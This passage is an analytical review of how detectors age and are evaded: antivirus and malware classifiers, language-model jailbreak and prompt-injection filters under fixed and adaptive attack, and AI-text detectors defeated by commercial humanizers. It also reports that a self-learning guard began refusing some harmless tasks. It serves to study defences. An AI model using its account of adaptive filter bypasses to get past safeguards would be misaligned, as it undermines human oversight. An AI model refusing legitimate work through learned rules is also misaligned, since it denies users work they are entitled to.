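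Botacin and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the products received updates and the malware stayed the same. Between August 2017 and December 2018, they collected new Windows programs and web pages from a worldwide source and from a Brazilian security response team. They submitted to VirusTotal those it had not received before, and resubmitted them daily for 30 days. With additional Linux and Android samples, the study covered 28,875 files and more than a million scans.

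The researchers measured what they call the attack opportunity window by taking the Windows programs that at least one product flagged on the 30th day and checking when detection began. On the first day, no product flagged more than half of them. In the worldwide collection, detection reached 55% within four days, but only about 65% by day 23 and 100% on day 29.

That last figure may reflect the length of the study. The calculation includes only files that some product flagged at the end, so the curve has to reach 100% by then, however long the study runs. A 60-day study might have reported a window of nearly 60 days. The calculation leaves out files that every product still missed after a month. The early part of the curve is more informative. On the first day, fully updated products missed most of the malware that they or their competitors would later recognise.

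Detection by one product also protects only that product's customers. By the end, only 10% of the products detected all the files in the set. The Brazilian files, many of them banking malware that targeted local users, took longer to be widely detected than the worldwide ones. The share of files that any product detected and the share of products that agreed on them were equal after 21 days for the Brazilian files and after 4 days for the worldwide ones.

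For a frozen detector, the result sets a minimum on what it would miss. A product whose updates stopped on the first day would have kept its first-day verdicts, apart from any help it got from online lookups or from watching a program run. More than half of these files would still have passed on day 29 and on every day after it. (Updates can also remove detections, so a frozen product would at least have kept those it had.)

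The study does not show why the products missed a file on the first day. The file's author may have tested it against them, or it may have been unfamiliar for some other reason. Products on VirusTotal can also differ from those on customers' machines, although Botacin and colleagues ran some locally and got consistent results.

A much larger collection, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to look at such files separately. It contains more than 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers retrieved each file's results within 24 hours of submission and again at least 90 days later, and made sure every apparently harmless file was rescanned at least 30 days after submission. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties flagged it, labelled it harmless if none did,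 and discarded the rest.

Joyce and colleagues collected a "challenge set" of 6,315 files that no product flagged at first, but that enough products flagged on a scan at least 30 days later for them to count as malicious. The size of this set can't be used to calculate an evasion rate, because the researchers capped ordinary malware at a fixed weekly quota and separately tried to collect as many challenge files as possible.

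The researchers then trained a classifier on ordinary files from the first 52 weeks and tested it, without updates, on files from the next 12 weeks. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one from the ordinary test files, the classifier scored the malicious one higher 99.7% of the time. When the malicious file came from the challenge files instead, the rate fell to 95.4%, so the classifier ranked the pair wrongly about fifteen times as often.

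The area under the precision-recall curve fell further, from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of this drop occurred because malicious files made up only about 2% of the challenge test, compared with half of the ordinary test set. This measure falls as malware gets rarer, even if the classifier performs equally well.

This comparison comes closer than the retrospective tests to separating the effects of evasion from those of age. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including the 52 in the training period, so most were no newer than the classifier's training files, and drift explains little of their difficulty. The classifier handled the ordinary test files well, though they were up to 12 weeks newer than the training data. Joyce and colleagues take this as a sign that it resists short-term drift.

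The classifier did worse on files that had passed every product on the first day than on files from malware families missing from its training data, so the novelty of a family does not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested it on 2,709 files from 75 such families, and it scored 0.899 on the precision-recall measure, although malicious files were even rarer in this test than in the challenge test.

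These results are consistent with malware authors checking their files against antivirus products before release, and with the features that get a file past those products also helping it past a classifier its author never tested. They do not prove either, because Joyce and colleagues selected the files by outcome, not by what the malware authors did, so some may have evaded detection by luck. The unfamiliar families may also have been easier to detect because several antivirus products already recognised them well enough to agree on a name.

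### Android detectors from 2008 to 2020

Twelve weeks is far shorter than the service life of text-moderation-007. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers a much longer period, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Researchers trained seven kinds of classifier under three conditions. In the same-year condition, they trained and tested each classifier on different apps from one year. In the second, they trained it on a single year and tested it on later years without updates. In the third, they retrained it on all the data up to a given year before testing it on later years.

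The classifiers used two kinds of features. Static features record what an app declares, such as the permissions it requests. Dynamic features count its requests to the operating system while it runs on a real phone or on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

To simulate evasion, the researchers altered these features with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the direction of change in each feature that would most increase a model's error, then takes one step in that direction. They applied the method to a simple stand-in model and tested the seven classifiers on the altered features. For static features, the method changed four or five of the 166 values on average. Attack success is the share of initially correct classifications that the changes made incorrect.

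The table gives the results for real phones. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy under attack fell below the same-year level.

| Features and condition | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Shortfall from same-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, never updated | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 |
| Static, retrained | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 |
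| Dynamic, never updated | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 |
| Dynamic, retrained | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 |

For static features, retraining removed most of the shortfall. Attack success was higher after retraining, although the study's text reports a reduction. In the emulator data, attack success was also higher for retrained classifiers (25.6%) than for those without updates (22.2%). For dynamic features, retraining on the full history lowered accuracy with or without an attack. Those classifiers may have learned outdated patterns from old apps.

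The figures summarise many models and years, and they are not consistent with one another as a single classifier's would be. A classifier that is right 86.1% of the time should still be right at least 70% of the time after an attack overturns 18.2% of its correct answers, but the reported figure is 59.6%. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than any one number.

Attack success against the typical static-feature classifier without updates was almost the same in later years as in the year of training. The median ratio between the two was 1.00 on real phones and 1.02 on the emulator, compared with 1.31 and 1.81 for retrained classifiers. Age alone did not usually make the attack more successful, and much of the loss in accuracy under attack came from apps that the old classifier would have misclassified without an attack. In several cases, however, mainly classifiers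 trained on the earliest years, accuracy fell faster under attack than without one, so drift seems to have made those classifiers easier to fool.

The study separates drift from attack more explicitly than the antivirus tests do, because the researchers applied the same artificial attack in every year. But no attacker in the experiment adapted by learning from a classifier's outputs or improving a method over the years. The drift in the data also includes real malware authors' efforts to evade the detectors of their time.

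The researchers also altered lists of features rather than working apps. They kept the values possible, so a permission was either present or absent and no count fell below zero, but they did not build apps to match. Spyware that needs a permission to read messages may be useless once that permission is removed. Some of the successful attacks may therefore correspond to no usable app, and those would not count as evasions. The very low success against dynamic features may also be artificial, because the researchers allowed each count to change by at most one. They warn that looser limits or more capable attackers could give different results.

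### Why some npm tools aged badly and others did not

The npm registry distributes packages of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. Anyone can publish there, and some packages steal passwords or other data from whoever installs them. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detection tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. They kept each tool's settings fixed for malware from all periods, so any change in its detection rate between periods came from changes in the malware.

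Some rates fell sharply and others barely changed. The last column of the table shows the share of harmless packages each tool flagged, derived from Guo and colleagues' error figures.

| Tool | How it decides | Malware detected | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | Above 97% in every period | 86% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known attacks | Above 91% from 2021 on | 1.5% |
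| ProfMal | A classifier reads a graph of the package's behaviour | 90% in 2021, 66% in 2023 | 1.7% |
| SAP (decision tree) | A classifier uses statistics such as counts of file types | 87% in 2021, 39% in 2023 | under 0.1% |
| Cerebro | A language model trained to recognise sequences of behaviour | 77% in 2022, 27% in 2024–25 | under 1% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that tools that examine what code does stay reliable, because attackers' goals stay the same, while tools that depend on how code looks age quickly. Packj is a poor example of the first kind because it flags 86% of harmless packages, and a detector that flagged everything would never miss an attack. IntelGuard is a better example because it combines a steady detection rate with few false positives. But it dates from 2026 and was tested on malware from 2025 or earlier, so its results do not show how well it would detect attacks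 that appear after its release.

The same problem affects the result for GuardDog, a rule-based tool that recovered to 91% after a weaker period. Guo and colleagues attribute the recovery to maintenance of the tool's rules. But they tested only one version, so the recovery does not show that an old version improved. More likely, people who had seen recent malware wrote rules that fit it.

SAP and ProfMal both did much worse on packages from 2023 than on those from 2021. Age alone doesn't explain the drop, because ProfMal was trained on more recent data than SAP and should otherwise have done at least as well on the 2023 packages as on the older ones. The 2023 malware was harder for both tools, regardless of when they were trained.

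Better disguise does not explain why later malware was harder to detect. Guo and colleagues searched every malicious package for eight kinds of evasion technique, such as scrambled text and checks for analysis software, and an expert reviewed each match. They found none in 80.3% of the packages. The share of malware with at least one technique fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25. Malicious packages also became simpler, with the average number of calls to sensitive functions falling from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. Many later attacks consisted of little more than one command that downloaded and ran something else.

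The detector SAP had learned from older malware to treat scrambled, random-looking text as a sign of an attack. Once attackers published short, plain scripts, their packages looked like harmless ones. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" and contrast it with concept drift, although convergence is a form of drift in the broader sense of the term.

The counts for individual techniques show that disguise can explain only a limited part of SAP's decline. At most about 27% of the malicious packages from 2023 used any of the eight techniques, and the share is lower if some packages used more than one. SAP missed about 60% of that year's malware. Even if it missed every disguised package, more than half of the packages it missed used no technique that the researchers could find.

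Disguised packages often evaded SAP and Cerebro, which caught no more than 26.6% of packages with scrambled text and about 5% of those that resisted analysis. Packj caught 86% and 100%, respectively. But packages with four or more disguise techniques set off more tools than packages with two or three, because heavy disguise is itself suspicious.

Attackers can adapt to a scanner without disguising their code. An attacker who tested several scripts against a scanner and kept the shortest one that passed would have adapted to it, yet Guo and colleagues would have found no evasion technique in the result. Their own explanation for the plain scripts is simpler. They suggest that most attackers have no need to hide because npm does not scan packages before publication. Attackers also had little reason to test against SAP and Cerebro, which come from academic research. If attackers ignored them,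 the two tools are the nearest equivalent in these studies to the untested detector in the ideal experiment, and most of their decline comes from drift. Attackers may still have been adapting to commercial scanners in ways that also made SAP and Cerebro less effective.

The packages all come from published collections and security advisories, so they exclude malware that nobody has caught yet, which is the most likely to come from attackers who adapt carefully. The antivirus and Android data have the same gap, so all of these studies measure drift better than they measure successful evasion.

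Guo and colleagues advise teams that are unwilling to retrain their classifiers every three months to use behaviour-based tools instead. Their data support frequent retraining in general but not that interval, since each period in the study lasted at least a year. SAP lost more than half of its detection rate between 2021 and 2023, and annual figures cannot show whether it did so gradually or within a few weeks of a change in attackers' habits. A short fixed service life limits the damage from gradual decline, but after a sudden change a provider may need to immediately replace even a version due to retire in three months.

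## Language-model filters under fixed and adaptive attack

Language-model filters are easier to study than antivirus products because researchers can attack a filter themselves, first with a fixed list of old attacks and then with attacks they revise after each failure.

### What a filter does beside a model

A filter is a detector that runs alongside a language model. An input filter scores the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output filter scores the response before the user sees it. If either score passes the threshold, the system usually shows a standard refusal. Filters guard against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

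Most models have their own safety training, so a successful attack has to get past both the filter and the model. A provider can retrain or replace a small filter much more often than a large model, which is slow and expensive to retrain.

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about acceptable content. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. In the second generation, a detector that needs little computing screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate filter, which reads the prompt and response together. The first detector can have a low threshold for flagging because a flag only leads to a closer check. In a month of real traffic, the new system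 refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and it adds about 1% to computing costs.

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which attackers can reuse for many different harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second generation, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. With only one found, the true rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 to one in 8 million, even if the attempts were independent.

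### Why a fixed list of attacks says little

Developers often test a filter on a published collection of known attacks. They may also have trained it on similar examples, so a good score may only mean that the filter recognises attacks like those in its training data, and a real attacker can use different ones.

Le and colleagues tested two fixed guards under fixed and adaptive attack, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and harmful requests from one benchmark. The guards were Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules in a stored collection. AutoDAN-Turbo, like X-Teaming, is an automated attack that revises its prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

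| Attack | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, plain requests | 25.9% | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| Fixed list, disguised requests | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about nine in ten of the plain requests on the fixed list that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. In a separate run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo needed a median of three rounds to succeed with no guard and four with either guard.

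Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests comes from having more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran 21 attack scenarios against language-model agents that kept no memory of earlier rounds. On the first try, 0–1% of attacks succeeded. Over 15 rounds, with the attacker revising after each response, 8.3–19.0% did. But even without revision, 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. First-try results therefore overstate how well the agents resist attack, but the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the increase came from the attacker's revisions.

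### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a filter gets worse when nobody is trying to evade it in particular. They trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts and followed it for nine more. Their data cover February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, which came from real conversations with a public chatbot.

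About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled these by hand. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. They come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 jailbreaks and their vote counts from archived copies of the site. They then drew ten a day, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, to imitate novices who pick popular jailbreaks and experienced users who follow trends. They paired nearly every jailbreak in the collection with a different harmful question so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the questions.

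At a threshold that flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month. The relative increase is large, but it is an average of only about 0.6 percentage points a month.

Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week in two ways. In one, humans labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the current detector labelled them, and the researchers added its labels to the training data as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed over the nine months.

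| Detector | Missed, with 1% of harmless prompts flagged | Missed, with 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because jailbreaks changed so little from week to week. The detector still recognised nearly all the new jailbreaks, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. Monthly retraining was also frequent enough, since in the last month of data a detector retrained monthly on its own labels missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained weekly.

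Retraining a detector on its own labels requires enough human labels at the start. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, its own labels contained more mistakes. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, it then missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months, compared with 2.0% for a detector that never changed. Label accuracy mattered much more than the retraining schedule, since retraining on human labels kept misses at 0.3% even when done every two months.

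How the researchers built their data affects how far these figures apply elsewhere. 76 jailbreaks account for 3,000 of the examples, so one that fooled the detector would count as a miss many times over, and a handful could explain much of the rise. The people who wrote the jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past chatbots, not this detector, which didn't exist yet. The detector therefore resembles the untested one in the ideal malware experiment, and its decline measures drift. Some of that drift comes from jailbreak writers responding to better safety training in the chatbots.

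Drift can also be sudden. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attack methods that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response, the weekly-retrained detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A second system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new kinds of attack for an analyst.

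### Twelve defences against attackers who revise

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would adapt, and tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

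Four of the 12 were filters. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service. The researchers compared them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker may have altered. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, as the agent.

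| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Revised attacks succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as with no filter. The medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, but even allowing for that, the number of queries is small in every row.

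With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter. When there was no filter, revised attacks succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who ran only the fixed test could have credited any of the four filters with a perfect score, even though the model scored the same without one.

Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the 12 defences, relies on a test prompt that attackers are not supposed to know. On one model, the automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked.

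These percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break, so they gave the attackers generous resources and set no tight limit on computing power. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. For some defences, the attacking model also received the section of the original paper that explained how the defence worked. A scenario counted as a success if any attempt within the budget succeeded.

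The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but were not told which defences were present. Together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. Individual submissions had a much lower success rate. In the PromptGuard challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the model.

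The effort required also varies between filters. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that automated probing took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's filter, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. However, the adaptive attacks also got past combinations of several filters.

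### Guards that learn from attacks

A guard might keep up with attackers who learn from each failure if it learns from each attack that succeeds. Le and colleagues' Self-Evolving Defense does this without retraining the model. It writes a rule after each successful attack that its judge recognises, and when a new request arrives, it adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions.

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against this guard 17.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% against the best fixed defence. The gap was smaller on GLM 5.2 (7.1% against 23.1%) and very small on Kimi K3 (10.4% against 12.2%). A capable judge alone does not explain the improvement, because GuardAgent used the same underlying model to check each action against a fixed set of rules and still let through 87.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

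In one test, the researchers let the guard learn from X-Teaming's attacks on 100 harmful requests, then froze one copy's rules while another copy kept learning. Over the whole run, attacks on GLM 5.2 succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen copy and 9.4% with the copy that kept learning. The frozen rules therefore provided most of the benefit. These rates include the first 100 requests, when the two copies were identical, so they understate the later difference. X-Teaming also had a fixed number of queries for each request, so the test doesn't show how the frozen copy would have fared against people who had studied it for months.

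Learning also made the guard refuse more legitimate work. Adding 14 rules derived from attacks raised refusals of harmless tasks on one benchmark from 0% to 5.1%. The agent's completion rate on those tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and to 63.1% when the guard kept learning during them. The judge mistook a few legitimate jobs for attacks because they involved a step that looks harmful by itself, and the resulting rules blocked similar jobs.

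The guard also started each benchmark with no rules and then faced a long series of related attacks, so the early ones prepared it well for the rest. A deployed guard might not have this advantage. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may do worse against attacks unlike any it has recorded.

In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attackers respond to newly learned rules. CAITLYN checks the text that an AI agent reads from files, searches and web pages. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a new detection rule, and the system accepts it only after testing it on known attacks and harmless text. Four such rules cut the success rate of a set of new prompt injections on three agents from 77.0–79.5% to 38.5–39.5%.

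The researchers then took 113 attacks that the updated system had blocked on one agent and let an automated attacker rewrite them. The attacker could read the four new rules and had five tries per case, learning each time only whether the text had passed. Fifty of the attacks could not be rewritten because the rules matched words essential to the attack. Of the other 63, 38 (60%) passed, or about a third of all 113.

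Liang and colleagues fed the 38 evasions back to CAITLYN, which caught all of them after one update. False positives rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, so a service checking 100,000 harmless texts a day would have 2,000 false alarms instead of 400. The researchers call the increase slight and conclude that the system closes such gaps rapidly.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the update was tested on the same 38 texts it was built from, which made this another test against a fixed list. The main experiment had no second round of rewriting against the new rules, so it doesn't show how many more tries the attacker would have needed, or whether each further round would add as many false positives as the first.

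Another experiment by Liang and colleagues did use fresh cases. They divided 200 attacks into nine families, let CAITLYN learn from some members of each family and tested it on the remaining members. Detection of these unseen attacks rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives, but remained far below the perfect score on the 38 rewritten texts.

CAITLYN produced four usable rules when it processed the attack families one at a time, but none when it received all the missed attacks together, because they were too varied for any candidate rule to meet the system's standards. The single large update used only about a fifth as much computation, so the comparison is uneven. Still, it suggests that a provider who saves a year of evasions for one release may learn less from them than one who handles each kind as it appears.

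### Why slow drift and fast defeat are compatible

The two studies measure different things, which is why a filter can lose half a percentage point a month in one and be bypassed within 50 queries in the other. Piet and colleagues measured an average across all users' attempts. Most people who want a jailbreak copy one that already works on the chatbot and have no reason to study a particular filter. Their habits change slowly. Nasr and colleagues measured whether one well-equipped attacker could succeed at least once, which depends on the filter's weakest points, even if ordinary users rarely find them.

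A frozen filter's average miss rate can look like it is drifting gently while one attacker gets through every time. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day and its filter misses two. One attacker then finds a reusable evasion and sends it 20 times a day. The filter now misses 22 of 1,020 attempts, or about 2.2%, including all 20 from this attacker. If the attacker posts the evasion on a site like JailbreakChat and it grows to half of all attempts, the miss rate jumps to about 50%, even though the filter is no easier to evade than it was the day before.

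The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to λ, the daily chance that someone finds the first reusable evasion. The miss rate depends at least as much on how widely people share evasions. The adaptive tests do not give a value for λ either, because they show what a determined attacker can do, not how many such attackers are active on a given day.

Retraining a filter on its own labels worked well against slow drift, but it could make a deliberate evasion harder to remove. The filter would label the attacker's 20 prompts as harmless, and the next version would learn from those labels. Human reviewers could correct the labels only if they saw the prompts, and a reviewer who checked 1,000 of the day's million prompts at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20.

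## AI-text detectors and the tools sold to evade them

Malware authors paid AVCheck to learn which of their files antivirus software failed to detect. People who want to get AI-written text past a detector can instead buy a "humanizer", a program that rewrites the text so that detectors score it as human. The seller tests rewrites against detectors, and the customer only has to paste in an essay.

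Writers have a lot to lose if a detector flags them. The leading AI conference NeurIPS used the commercial detector Pangram in 2026 to screen one category of submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026).

### What the score measures

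An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Pangram and GPTZero, two of the best-known commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Other detectors need no such training and use a language model to measure statistical properties of the text, such as how predictable its words are.

Detector scores reflect wording and cannot show who had the ideas. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15. The detector Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the improved versions, although the research was the same.

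Humanizers exploit detectors' dependence on wording. Karr and colleagues compared 2,568 abstracts before and after a humanizer called Undetectable AI rewrote them. The share of long words fell from 18.4% to 13.8%, and the share of words from a standard academic vocabulary list fell from 15.7% to 12.1%. Both kinds of words are associated with high detector scores. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 229 words instead of 180. Undetectable AI does not publish its method, so these changes may not be why the rewrites evade detection.

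### A market that keeps testing

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 commercial humanizers. *Humanized but Still True* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes two public leaderboards that compare such tools every month. The leaderboards run 11 to 14 humanizers on a fixed set of AI-written texts and publish the rewrites with scores from five to seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, one leaderboard covered 33 texts, 11 humanizers and seven detectors, for a total of 2,541 scores.

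Buyers can use the leaderboards to choose a tool, but humanizer developers can also use them to learn, without querying a detector, which rewrites pass. Each detector update makes some of these results obsolete, as happens with AVCheck's clean scans.

Undetectable AI offers a refund if a detector flags its output, according to Karr and colleagues' survey of vendors' claims. That gives customers a reason to report failures and helps the company learn what to fix. The refund covers only the price of the rewrite, so students still bear most of the risk of being accused of cheating.

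A humanizer is harder to block than a reused spam message or malware file because its customers share a rewriting method, and every text it produces is different. A provider that stores flagged texts and rejects copies would stop almost none of the humanizer's output.

### Two tests a year apart

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. They had four language models write matching passages, then ran all the AI text through the humanizer StealthGPT. Karr and colleagues used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. For each abstract, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions, which Undetectable AI then rewrote.

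| | Jabarian and Imas, August 2025 | Karr and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 1,992 from each of four models | 1,926 from one model |
| Humanizer | StealthGPT | Undetectable AI, version 11 |
| Threshold | Chosen for each detector and genre | 0.50 |
| Pangram missed, before humanizing | 0–2% | 14–19% |
| Pangram missed, after humanizing | 0–5% | 97–99% |
| GPTZero missed, before humanizing | 0–7% | 38–44% |
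| GPTZero missed, after humanizing | 26–77% | 96% |

The ranges in the 2025 column cover different genres and source models, and those in the 2026 column cover two publication periods. Jabarian and Imas also tested Originality.ai, which missed 2–21% of the humanized passages.

The two studies set thresholds differently. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that best separated human from AI text in their own collection, which makes every detector look better. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. The humanizer results appear to use the same thresholds.

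This difference explains very little of the gap for Pangram. Of the 1,008 humanized texts based on abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 34 at a threshold of 0.50. Karr and colleagues' score summaries imply that at most one other text scored above about 0.001, so lowering the threshold even to 0.002 would have caught at most that one.

The AI texts in the 2026 study were harder to detect even before humanizing, because two of the three versions started from the human abstract. For the third, the model wrote a new abstract from the article alone, which is closer to what Jabarian and Imas tested. Among the 306 papers from 2013–15, Pangram missed 2.6% of these new abstracts before humanizing and all of them afterwards.

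The remaining differences between the studies are the humanizer, the kind of text and the detector version. Neither study tested the other's humanizer, so Undetectable AI might have defeated Pangram in 2025 too, and StealthGPT might still have failed against it in 2026.

The comparison is even less informative about frozen versions, because Pangram's maker kept updating it. Jabarian and Imas used the May 2025 interface, Karr and colleagues used version 3.2, and Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used version 4.1 on news articles from November 2026. Pangram's near-total failure in the 2026 study therefore can't be used to estimate λ for a frozen version.

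On the October leaderboard, seven detectors rated Undetectable AI's rewrites only 13% likely to be human on average, the lowest score among the 11 tools. Updates since Karr and colleagues' test may have made detectors better at recognizing these rewrites, but the leaderboard also used different texts and possibly different settings. Jabarian and Imas expected results like theirs to become outdated quickly and recommended routine public audits.

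Detectors miss some AI text because their developers choose to limit false positives. Pangram says several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing. Karr and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they used a general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, as a detector. It still caught 70–80% of the humanized texts but also flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013–15.

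### Text that passes without any probing

Some AI text gets past detectors even though nobody has tested it against one. Developers first train a language model, called a base model, to continue existing text, most of it written by people. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which produces the instruction-tuned models used in chatbots.

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model the first sentences of 256 human-written passages and scored what the models wrote next. The table shows the average probability of human authorship for the text written by Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

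| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The pattern was similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the first sentence was AI-written. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond largely to the effects of instruction tuning. In support of this, they trained instruction-tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, without using any detector, and the models' text regained much of its human score.

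This puts the first evasion on the day the version was released. A shorter service life would not have prevented it, and a new version helps only if its developers deal with the weakness. Xu and colleagues expect commercial detectors to adapt.

A base model continues a passage, so it may not produce the essay that someone asked for. To address this, Xu and colleagues trained base models to paraphrase, again without using detector scores. The paraphrases scored as more human on both detectors with each round of rewriting, but their meaning gradually drifted from the original.

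AI text can also evade detectors by imitating a particular writer. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human passages, plain AI text and AI text that copied a specific author's style. The Decoder reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plain AI text, but their detection rates dropped sharply when the AI models generating the text had samples of the author's writing to imitate.

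### What humanizers do to facts

A rewrite that gets past a detector is an evasion only if it still serves the customer's purpose. In one of Jabarian and Imas's examples, StealthGPT rewrote a short AI-written passage on respectful language for people with dwarfism and credited the advice to a 2017 recommendation by the "Council of Mayo Clinic", which the original never mentioned. In another, the rewrite of an article about a failed bill in North Dakota's Senate added a "recent court loss".

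Wang and colleagues measured such damage across the October leaderboard. Their program extracted numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases from each source text and checked whether they remained in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one such detail. The table shows five of the 11 tools, with the average probability of human authorship that the seven detectors gave each tool's rewrites.

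| Humanizer | Human probability | Texts with any detail altered | Texts with a number, date or name altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 96% | 13 of 20 | 11 of 19 |
| UndetectedGPT | 87% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 19 |
| HIX Bypass | 77% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 19 |
| StealthGPT | 60% | 11 of 20 | 10 of 19 |
| Undetectable AI | 13% | 11 of 20 | 6 of 19 |

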